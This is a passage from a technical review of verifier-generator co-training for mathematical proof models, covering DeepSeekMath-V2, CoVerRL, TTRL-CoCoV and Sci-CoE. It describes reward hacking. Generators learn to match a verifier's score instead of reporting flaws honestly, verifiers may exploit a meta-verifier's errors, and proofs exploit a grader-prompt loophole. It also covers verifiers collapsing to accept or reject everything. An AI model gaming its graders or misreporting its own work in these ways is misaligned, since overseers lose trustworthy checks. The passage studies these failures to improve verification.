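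The verifier sees a problem and a proof but no reference solution. It lists the flaws it finds and gives a score. If it follows the required format, its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so scoring a proof 1 when the expert gave it 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5.

This reward ignores the list of flaws, so a verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the flaws. To prevent this, experts also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward for each analysis by the meta-verifier's rating of that analysis.

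Verifiers often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 expert-labeled proofs in university mathematics. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis. The researchers selected proofs on which another verifier was inconsistent, so the rejection rate for ordinary invalid proofs may be higher.

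After the DeepSeek verifier was trained with the meta-verifier, the average quality rating of its analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so part of the gain could come from exploiting the meta-verifier's mistakes.

The meta-verifier can remove false alarms, which protects the correct-acceptance rate, but it can't find flaws that the verifier missed. Its instructions tell it to treat an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors.

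### The generator's two rewards

The generator writes a proof and then analyzes and scores it in the same format as the verifier. Shao and colleagues added this step because the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. For output in the right format, the reward is

0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own score, and *m* is the rating of the generator's analysis. With *m* set to 1, the formula gives these rewards:

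| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, and the verifier finds the flaw | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, and the verifier finds the flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, but the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Wrong, but the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Reporting an error increases the generator's reward only when the verifier has found an error too. If the generator detects a flaw that the verifier missed, reporting it lowers the reward by 0.24. The generator therefore learns to predict the verifier's score, which is the same as honest self-assessment only when the verifier is right.

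In each round, the researchers train the verifier first, then start the generator from the verifier's weights and train it on the verifier's scores. Before the next round, they fine-tune a single checkpoint on selected outputs so that it can both verify and generate proofs, and the new verifier starts from that checkpoint. The verifier stays fixed while the generator trains, but the combined checkpoint can carry shared blind spots and leniency into the next round.

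### How the labels became automatic

New proofs from a better generator need new labels. As the errors became subtler, Shao and colleagues began showing experts several verifier analyses of each proof, so that the experts could review the reported flaws. This saves time, but experts who work from the verifier's list are more likely to overlook a flaw that isn't on it. The human labels had therefore probably become less independent of the verifier before labeling was automated.

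The fully automatic procedure works as follows:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof *n* times.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every analysis that reports a flaw *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets a score of 1.
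5. All other proofs are dropped or go to experts.

The paper doesn't give values for *n*, *m* or *k*. Suppose *n* is 8 and *k* is 2, and three analyses score a proof 0 while the other five score it 1. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three, the label is 0. If it confirms one, the proof is dropped or goes to an expert. If it confirms none, the label is 1. So a wrong proof can get the top label because every analysis misses the flaw or because the meta-verifier dismisses a real flaw.

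In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. The paper's only evidence that the labels are accurate is a statement that quality checks found them well aligned with expert judgments. It does not report how many proofs were checked or the level of agreement. Even high agreement would not show whether the verifier kept its advantage, because overall agreement can stay the same while the catch rate halves, as in the earlier two-round example.

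Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report such a check more fully in *ProofVerifier*. They kept a label only if five judgments from three models agreed. People then checked samples of at least 30 proofs from each of 30 combinations of problem source, prompting method and generator. The researchers rejected 12 combinations because people disagreed with the unanimous labels too often. In the 18 they accepted, agreement averaged 94.3%. The checking took under 100 hours, while labeling everything by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 or more, so an audit is practical for a large labeling project.

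### What the published results measure

| Measurement | Source of the grades | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the verifier's analyses | Meta-verifier | 0.85 before training with the meta-verifier, 0.96 after |
| 91 competition problems, single attempts | Final verifier, 8 votes per proof | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five fields |
| 31 olympiad shortlist problems, up to 8 attempts in sequence | Final verifier, 32 votes per proof | Scores rose with more attempts |
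| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate competition | Experts | 118 of 120 points |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini uses DeepSeek's verifier as the grader. Only DeepSeek's generator was trained to score well with earlier versions of that verifier, so the comparison favors DeepSeek.

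The self-refinement results have a similar problem. The generator revised each proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or ran out of attempts. The verifier's scores rose with more attempts, and it gave higher than average scores to the proofs that the generator had rated best. This shows that the two models' scores agree, which the reward trained them to do, but both models could also give high scores to proofs that are wrong.

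The competition results are better evidence, because experts graded them. The final model both generated and verified the proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, analyzed each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. It fully solved 20 problems across the three competitions, and Shao and colleagues report that its proofs for those problems passed all 64 analyses. Even if no wrong proof also passed, 20 correct proofs out of 20 would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 14% among proofs that pass all 64 analyses (at 95% confidence).

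The first result compares the verifier before and after a change to its reward, and all the others come from the final models. DeepSeekMath-V2 presents extra verification as a way to maintain the generation–verification gap as the generator improves, but it doesn't report the gap or the verifier's catch rate for any round.

### What more votes can fix

In principle, the method works for flaws that the verifier catches occasionally. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. A label based on all 64 is far better than the verdict from a single analysis, and training on it can teach the verifier to find such flaws in one attempt. The extra computation can then go to harder flaws.

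More analyses also produce more false alarms. If each analysis has a 2% chance of reporting a flaw in a correct proof, 64 independent analyses will wrongly fault 73% of correct proofs at least once. If the meta-verifier dismisses 95% of these false alarms, the figure falls to 6%. Checking the reported flaws therefore makes it practical to use so many analyses.

But none of this helps with a flaw that every analysis misses. Suppose a single analysis accepts 70% of wrong proofs, and a proof passes only if all analyses accept it. The share of wrong proofs that pass depends on how far the errors are shared:

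| Errors | 1 analysis | 8 analyses | 64 analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with a 70% chance of missing any flaw | 70% | 6% | Almost 0% |
| Fully shared, so that all analyses miss the same 70% of flaws | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mixed: all analyses miss 10% of flaws, and each misses the rest independently two-thirds of the time | 70% | 14% | 10% |

In the mixed case, going from 1 analysis to 8 is a large improvement, but the share then levels off near 10%, so the early gain doesn't show that more computation will keep helping.

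Training can raise that floor, because the generator gets full reward for errors that every analysis misses. The next verifier then learns to accept those errors, as with Soft-SVeRL's replay data. Every Soft-SVeRL run with safeguards included gold examples to counter this, but DeepSeek's last two rounds added no new expert labels.

### How independent the votes are

Studies of judge panels suggest that shared errors are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth is

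*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

which gives the figure of about two that Gupta and Joshi cite for nine judges. At the same correlation, 64 judges would be worth only 2.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth 3.5, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't account for the shared errors. Neither study involved proofs. But both used panels of different models, and 64 samples from one model would probably have even more errors in common.

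*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier system in which a model repeatedly revised its olympiad proofs using feedback from a grader. On 28 of 30 problems, the system produced a solution that got full marks from its own grader in five separate calls. A grader with access to reference solutions judged most of these solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the grader's prompt, which more calls with the same prompt would not have closed. The system involved no training, so revision alone was enough to produce proofs that exploited the loophole.

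Votes are more useful when the verifier checks something different for each one. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that checking separate segments of a proof closely was much more efficient than repeatedly reviewing the whole proof.

### Independent gradings and partial replications

No one appears to have repeated DeepSeek's full alternation between training the verifier and training the generator. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) call the pipeline expensive and hard to reproduce, because the training data and reward functions are not available and several stages need human judgment. They trained a small model on DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs instead.

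However, outside researchers have regraded its published proofs for the benchmark IMO-ProofBench. DeepSeek's experts had given the model 99.0% on the basic problems and 61.9% on the advanced ones, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had another DeepSeek model grade each advanced proof 64 times. The average was 73.8%, about 12 points above the experts' score, because averaging removed the noise in the grades but not the grader's leniency.

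When the researchers instead gave a proof 0 if any of its 64 grades was 0, the score fell to 57.7%, about 4 points below the experts' figure. So some of the grading attempts had found serious flaws that averaging had hidden, which supports DeepSeek's decision to look for the lowest score. But the researchers chose this rule after seeing the discrepancy, and the model and the experts may have faulted different proofs even though their totals were similar.

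Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, tested repeated votes more directly. Their system uses three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and borrows DeepSeek's search method and most of its reward design, but not its reward for self-assessment. They audited 300 proofs, using a jury of three models from other companies in place of gold labels.

| Votes needed to accept a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
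|---|---|---|
| All 8 from the general version | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| All 8 from the reinforcement-learning version | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| All 8 from the fine-tuned version | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| All 16 from the last two versions | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of the same 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The fine-tuned version alone accepted eight wrong proofs. Adding eight votes from the reinforcement-learning version removed six of them, but adding eight from the general version removed only two, so the benefit of extra votes depended on which model they came from. The strictest rule had a low rate of false acceptance, but it also rejected four-fifths of the correct proofs.

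Two of the 25 proofs that the 16-vote panel accepted did not get full marks from the jury. One had a minor formal error. The other was worthless, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. Both had also received all eight votes from the general version, so three versions of one model had wrongly accepted the worthless proof in all 24 votes.

The outside jury can make the same errors as the panel. At the IMO in 2026, official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, while the Nemotron panel and the jury each gave it about 32. The difference came from two problems on which the submitted proofs earned one point each and the models gave too much partial credit. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. Under the strict rule of unanimous acceptance, the panel accepted neither of these proofs, and the four it did accept all received full marks. But because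 the jury made the same mistake as the panel in awarding partial credit, the audit's 1.1% could be too low.

### The audit that would settle it

An expert audit in every training round would show whether the verifier keeps up with the generator. Experts would grade random samples of the proofs labeled 1, the proofs labeled lower and the proofs the procedure dropped, without seeing the labels or the verifier's analyses. The sample labeled 1 would show how often accepted proofs are wrong, and all three samples together would show how often wrong proofs get the top label. Experts often disagree by a point or more, so each proof would need at least two graders, and the audit would need a way to resolve disagreements.

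The same audit could separate random errors from shared ones by running the verifier 1, 8 and 64 times on each proof that experts found to be wrong. If the share of these proofs that pass keeps falling toward zero as runs are added, the extra computation is working as Shao and colleagues hope. If it levels off, the remaining share estimates how many of the wrong proofs have flaws that every analysis misses. If that share rises from one training round to the next, the verifier would be falling behind on errors that extra votes can't fix.

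Formal proofs could supply some of the labels with less effort. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) has a model write each proof in both ordinary language and the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses Lean to label the individual steps. Training on these labels raised a small verifier's accuracy on the steps of 200 held-out proofs from 48.2% to 74.7%, compared with 60.3% after training on the human-labeled PRM800K. Lean doesn't rely on a language model to notice errors, so it can expose errors that language models miss in every vote, as long as the formal version makes the same argument as the written one.

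## CoVerRL and related runs: co-training without gold labels

DeepSeek's verifier learned from expert scores before it took over the labeling. CoVerRL, which Pan and colleagues published in March 2026, trains without gold labels. Its training problems come from MATH and have known answers, but the researchers used those answers only for measurement. CoVerRL therefore shows how a verifier develops when it learns only from the model's own votes and verdicts.

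### What the model trains on

The model samples 32 solutions to each problem and takes the majority answer as the pseudo-label. The same model then filters the problems by judging up to eight of each problem's solutions that reach this answer. If a problem passes, 16 of its 32 solutions train the generator.

The verifier trains on two sets of verdicts of equal size. The first covers solutions that reach the majority answer, with "correct" as the target verdict, and the second covers a solution that reaches the rarest answer, with "incorrect" as the target. Whenever the verifier rejects a solution from either set, the model writes six revisions and earns a reward for each one that reaches the majority answer.

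GRPO compares the verdicts within each set, so the size of the update depends on how much they vary. Pan and colleagues show that the update grows with their standard deviation, √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability that the verifier accepts. If a verifier accepts 95% of majority solutions and 50% of the rarest ones, the standard deviation is 0.22 for the first set and 0.50 for the second. Training then focuses mostly on rejection, its weaker skill. But a verifier that accepted everything would learn nothing from either set, because both standard deviations would be zero.

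### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

Label accuracy is the share of problems whose pseudo-label is correct. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those an answer key would give.

When the label is right, every reward for that problem is right too. When the label is wrong, solutions that reach it wrongly earn 1, and solutions that reach the true answer wrongly earn 0. As in the majority-vote runs described earlier, most rewards can still be right if the wrong solutions are scattered over many answers. If *L* is the label accuracy and *m* is the share of wrong rewards on mislabeled problems, then

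reward accuracy = *L* + (1 − *L*) × (1 − *m*)

In the divisibility problem, four of the eight solutions reach the false majority answer of 41 and three reach the true answer of 33, so *m* is 7/8.

Zuo and colleagues' test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains on majority votes without a verifier. Pan and colleagues compared it with CoVerRL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| | TTRL | CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|
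| Label accuracy | Stayed near 70% | Rose from 75% to 88% |
| Reward accuracy | Fell from about 95% to about 80% | Stayed above 90% |

The paper doesn't state the source of the labels used for these curves, but it must be the answer key, because both accuracies would be 100% by definition if they were measured against the majority vote.

The formula shows what went wrong in TTRL. With label accuracy at 70%, a reward accuracy of 95% means that about 17% of the rewards on mislabeled problems were wrong. When reward accuracy fell to 80%, that share rose to about 67%. Label accuracy had stayed about the same, but the solutions to mislabeled problems had converged on the false answer. A developer who tracked only label accuracy would have missed this failure, known as the consensus trap.

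CoVerRL only partly escaped the trap. Its reward accuracy for first attempts averaged 91% over the run. If it was also about 91% at the end, when label accuracy was 88%, about three-quarters of the rewards on the remaining mislabeled problems were wrong. The samples on those problems agreed about as strongly as in TTRL. CoVerRL kept its rewards accurate by having fewer wrong labels, but apparently did little to keep solutions diverse where the label was wrong.

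The rewards for verdicts were least reliable for the largest model. On average, 90% were right for Qwen3-1.7B, 95% for Llama-3.2-3B and 87% for Qwen2.5-7B. The rarest answer is seldom the true one, so most of the wrong targets are probably "correct" targets given to false majority answers. If the rarest answer were always wrong, about 26% of the "correct" targets for Qwen2.5-7B would be mistaken. Such errors train the verifier to accept the generator's most common mistakes.

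### What the filter catches

Pan and colleagues also report the filter's error rates. Their "false positive rate" is the share of correct majority answers that the filter discards, whereas a false positive is usually a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The 5% they report therefore means a correct-acceptance rate of 95%. Their "true negative rate" is the share of wrong majority answers that the filter removes, which is the catch rate, so the false acceptance rate is one minus their true negative rate.

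| Filter on Qwen3-1.7B's majority answers | Steps 0–50 | Steps 100–234 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | About 22% | Nearly 50% |
| Correct-acceptance rate | About 95% | About 95% |
| False acceptance rate | About 78% | About 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.17 | 0.45 |

These rates must also be based on gold labels, since every majority answer would count as correct if the vote were the standard. They also measure performance on fresh outputs, because the filter judges the current generator's answers. J more than doubled while the generator was improving. DeepSeekMath-V2 doesn't provide this kind of evidence. Still, half of the wrong majority answers passed the filter late in training.

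The rates describe a majority of up to eight verdicts, so a single verdict may be less reliable. They also leave out wrong answers that lost the vote.

The acceptance rates and label accuracies together give an estimate of how accurate the majority answers were before filtering. Filtering multiplies the odds that a label is right by the ratio of the correct-acceptance rate to the false-acceptance rate. At the start, this ratio is 0.95 / 0.78, or about 1.2. A label accuracy of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so the odds before filtering were about 2.5 to 1, or 71%, which is close to TTRL's 70%. At the end, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, so a label accuracy of 88% implies an accuracy of about 79% before filtering.

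On these figures, the filter's verification advantage grew from about 4 points to about 9. The normalized advantage, the net fraction of wrong labels it removes, rose from 13% to 42%. If the filter had kept its initial error rates, better majority answers alone would have raised label accuracy to about 82%. A little over half of the improvement in label accuracy therefore came from the generator, and the rest from the verifier.

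This estimate is rough because the label accuracies come from the two ends of the run, while Pan and colleagues averaged the error rates over long stretches of it. The sample counts also don't quite match the error rates, which imply that the filter dropped 10% to 14% of problems. An average of only 799 of a possible 1,024 first attempts per step remained for training, so 22% were dropped. Some problems may have left the batch for other reasons, for instance because all 32 solutions agreed and there was no rarest answer to reject.

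The filter did less well on confident errors. On problems where more than a fifth of the solutions gave the majority answer, its catch rate was only about 40% after step 100. These errors should become more common, since training makes the samples agree increasingly often.

### Testing the accuracy table against constant verdicts

The paper's main verifier result is accuracy, which rose from 55.8% to 81.2% for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH500 and from 54.0% to 86.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because of the base-rate problem described earlier, these figures need a comparison with the accuracy of a verifier that always gives the same verdict.

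Such a comparison depends on whose solutions the verifier judged. Pan and colleagues don't state this explicitly, but in their evaluation the model solves each problem and then judges its own solution, and they describe a separate test as going beyond the model's own responses. The accuracy table therefore almost certainly covers the model's first attempts. A verifier that always accepted them would have an accuracy equal to the share that are correct, and one that always rejected them would have an accuracy equal to the share that are incorrect.

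The table below compares each trained verifier's accuracy with the accuracy of always accepting or always rejecting answers, whichever is higher. AMC and AIME24 are sets of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Trained model | MATH500 | AMC | AIME24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.2% vs. 69.0% | 64.4% vs. 64.0% | 48.9% vs. 90.2% | 57.9% vs. 67.1% |
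| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.2% vs. 55.9% | 76.2% vs. 71.7% | 75.6% vs. 83.7% | 55.2% vs. 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5% vs. 76.8% | 70.9% vs. 52.4% | 58.8% vs. 85.4% | 58.4% vs. 63.8% |

Always answering "accept" is the better constant verdict on MATH500, and always answering "reject" is better on the other three benchmarks. All three verifiers beat the better constant verdict on MATH500 and AMC, although Qwen3-1.7B beats it on AMC by less than half a point. All three do worse than it on AIME24 and GPQA.

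Much of the reported gain in verifier accuracy on MATH500 comes from improvement in the generator. For Qwen3-1.7B, the accuracy of a verifier that accepted every answer would have risen from 53.5% to 69.0%, simply because more of the generator's answers were correct. The actual verifier's lead over that baseline grew from 2 to 12 percentage points.

A verifier that is less accurate than a constant verdict can still be useful. One that accepted 95% of correct answers and caught 40% of wrong ones would score about 58% on GPQA, which is what Qwen3-1.7B scored, and its J would be 0.35. Accuracy alone can't distinguish such a verifier from one with no ability.

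The accuracy figures are more informative on AIME24, where nearly all first attempts are wrong and accuracy is therefore close to the catch rate. Qwen3-1.7B caught between 8% and 12% of its errors before training and between 43% and 54% afterwards, whatever its correct-acceptance rate was. The verifier looks worst on this benchmark, but the increase shows that it learned to reject answers, though not that it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

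The gains are less consistent on GPQA, which is outside the mathematics the models trained on. Llama's accuracy as a verifier fell there from 56.9% to 55.2%. All three models improved by 10 to 11 points on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a fixed test with solutions from other sources. This suggests that what they learned applies beyond their own solutions.

### How much the generator gained from the verifier

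Pan and colleagues removed parts of CoVerRL one at a time and measured Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy against the benchmarks' answer keys. The averages below cover the four benchmarks. In the last column, the model could revise a solution after rejecting it.

| Run | First attempts | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| TTRL without problems on which fewer than 20% of solutions agree | 35.2% | 35.0% |
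| CoVerRL with a frozen verifier | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| CoVerRL without the filter | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| CoVerRL with TTRL's clipping limit | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |

With a frozen verifier, the model did barely better than with TTRL, and revising its answers didn't help. This fits the accuracy figures from before training, which suggest that the untrained verifier accepted almost everything. A verifier that rarely rejects answers removes few wrong labels and prompts few revisions.

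This is good evidence that the verifier needs training of some kind. It doesn't show that an initially reliable verifier falls behind, because this one was weak from the start. The paper also gives no error rates for the verifier. It isn't clear how far the verifier was frozen, because the two roles share weights, so training can still change its verdicts even when they are left out of the training data.

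Training the verifier seems to help even when its verdicts aren't used for filtering. Without the filter, first attempts were 1.5 points better than with TTRL, perhaps because practice in checking and revising also improves solving. The filter added another 2.3 points.

Adding a simple threshold to TTRL, which dropped problems with little agreement among solutions, gave it more than half of CoVerRL's gain on first attempts without a verifier. But as the solutions became more alike during training, wrong answers also passed the threshold, and label accuracy fell back to the level of TTRL without the threshold. The verifier's filter kept improving over the same period.

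CoVerRL used a looser clipping limit (0.28) than TTRL (0.2), which complicates the main comparison. This limit restricts how much a single update can raise the probability of a token. When both methods use the same limit, CoVerRL's lead on first attempts shrinks from 3.8 points to 1.3. TTRL's training collapsed with the looser limit, so the verifier may have helped partly by keeping CoVerRL's training stable under a setting that benefits the generator.

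The verifier also needed to write out its reasoning. When the researchers turned off extended reasoning, its responses shrank from more than 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 steps. It came to state only that the answer was correct or wrong, and verification accuracy stayed well below that of the run with reasoning.

### TTRL+PAG: a verifier that rejects everything

Pseudo-labels can also make a verifier too strict. Pan and colleagues combined TTRL's majority votes with PAG, a method by Jiang and colleagues in which a model checks and then revises its solutions. When majority answers replaced the true answers that PAG normally uses, Llama-3.2-3B ended up rejecting nearly every solution.

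The catch rate rose to almost 100%, which would look like success on its own, but the correct-acceptance rate fell to almost zero, so J was also near zero. The verifier was rejecting nearly everything, which is the opposite of the always-yes collapse in Soft-SVeRL and the same end state that Tango reports before data reweighting. The paper defines both rates by whether answers are truly correct and plots them beside accuracy, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the rates were computed with gold labels.

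The damage then spread to the generator. Because the model rejected correct solutions and then revised them, accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. Accuracy on first attempts collapsed soon afterwards.

Pan and colleagues blame the mix of training examples. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble each other, while wrong solutions vary a lot, so without balancing, the verifier learns mainly what wrong solutions look like. CoVerRL uses equally large sets of verdicts to prevent this. However, it also replaces PAG's learning algorithm, PPO, with GRPO, so we can't tell from the comparison which change made the difference.

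### TTRL-CoCoV: a frozen verifier and an updated one

In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) developed TTRL-CoCoV and used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on 14,000 mathematics problems without the answers. The model samples 64 solutions to each problem, and the method uses the verifier only when too few of them agree on the most common answer.

| Agreement | Label for the generator | What the verifier does |
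|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | Majority answer | Trains on up to three common answers, using the majority answer as the correct one |
| 40% to 60% | Majority answer | Nothing |
| Below 40% | The most common answer that the verifier accepts in more than half of eight attempts | Chooses the label from up to five common answers and trains on it |

If agreement is below 40% and the verifier accepts none of the answers, training skips the problem. The verifier receives only the proposed answer, not the solution, and tries to check it by substituting it back into the problem, so smooth writing in the solution can't affect its verdict.

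The researchers chose this design after measuring how much more accurate the verifier's choice of label was than the majority vote. The advantage peaked at more than 5 points when agreement was low and was close to zero when agreement was moderate or high. The verifier therefore helps on hard problems but does not prevent the consensus trap. A false answer with 60% agreement becomes the label without any check, and the verifier is also trained to accept it.

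Even so, Li and colleagues report that TTRL-CoCoV's reward accuracy stayed at about 80%, while TTRL's dropped to about 40% late in training. TTRL-CoCoV's label accuracy ended near 70%, about 20 points above TTRL's. As in CoVerRL, measuring these accuracies requires gold labels.

The figures for TTRL aren't quite consistent, though. Its reported label accuracy is about 50%, and reward accuracy can't be lower than label accuracy if both cover the same problems. Rounding, different batches or a different definition could explain the conflict. The direction of both curves is more reliable than the exact numbers.

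The experiment most relevant to co-training compared an updated verifier with a frozen one. As the generator trained, the frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35%, while the updated verifier's fell to a low level. The PRIME result was similar, with a fixed reward model losing accuracy and an updated one gaining it. Both comparisons are limited because each verifier judged a different generator.

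It is also weaker evidence than PRIME's, because it is unclear from the description whether the error curves were measured against gold labels or pseudo-labels. With pseudo-labels, "error" would mean disagreement with the labels used in training. An updated verifier is trained to agree with those labels, so its error rate would fall even if they were wrong. A frozen verifier's error rate would rise if the labels drifted toward false answers, even if its judgment was as accurate as before.

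The error rate also combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Since at most one of several different answers to a problem can be correct, a verifier that rejected every answer would be wrong at most a third of the time with three candidates and a fifth with five. The frozen verifier's 35% error rate is no better than that when the model gives three or more different answers. An updated verifier could therefore lower its error rate just by rejecting more answers.

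Li and colleagues penalize wrong acceptances more heavily than wrong rejections. This lowered what they call the false positive ratio to about 0.6, but they don't define the ratio where they report it. If it were the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the verifier would catch only about 40% of them, which is hard to reconcile with a low overall error rate when most candidates are wrong. The ratio may instead be the share of the verifier's mistakes that are wrong acceptances.

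Freezing the verifier lowered the generator's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 from 18.2% to 9.8%, and its pass@16 from 47.0% to 28.8%. But much of the method's overall gain depends on a bonus for solutions that match the label and are unusually short or long, which is meant to keep them varied. Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 35.8% with neither the verifier nor the bonus, 37.0% with only the verifier, and 42.3% with both. On two of the five, adding only the verifier slightly lowered accuracy. High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that this verifier judged well.

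### Sci-CoE: gold labels first, then none

Answers to scientific questions often can't be tested quickly. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both solutions and verification strategies, which are instructions for checking a solution. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, applies each strategy to each solution and returns a verdict. The judge stays fixed, so co-training changes the instructions it receives but not how well it follows them.

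Sci-CoE uses gold labels in its first stage, which has 4,000 questions with known answers. A verification strategy earns a positive reward only if it accepts every correct solution, and the reward grows with the share of wrong solutions it rejects. The second stage uses up to 30,000 questions without answers. A solution's reward is the share of strategies it passes, and solutions that pass at least 80% of them count as correct when the strategies are scored.

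Rewarding only agreement encourages strategies that any solution would pass. Under this reward, the model's strategies became nearly identical and often checked little more than the format. He and colleagues therefore added rewards for strategies that differ from each other but stay on topic. Variety helped in one of their examples, where a solution to a chemical engineering problem gave six plates for a separation column instead of the correct seven. A broad check of the steps accepted the solution, but a strategy that recalculated the column stage by stage rejected it.

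The researchers tracked the accuracy of solutions and strategies during training on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and both improved. Solution accuracy is based on gold labels, but the paper doesn't define accuracy for strategies, so it isn't clear what the strategy curve measures. On three fixed tests of verification, Qwen3-8B improved by only 0.6 to 1.0 points.

The ablations suggest that the initial gold labels mattered. Qwen3-8B answered 61.6% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly before training. Without the diversity rewards, it reached 63.1% when training began with the labeled stage but fell to 58.1% when it skipped that stage. The outside judge also mattered, since the model scored 59.6% when it carried out its own strategies and 64.1% with the full method trained on the same amount of unlabeled data.
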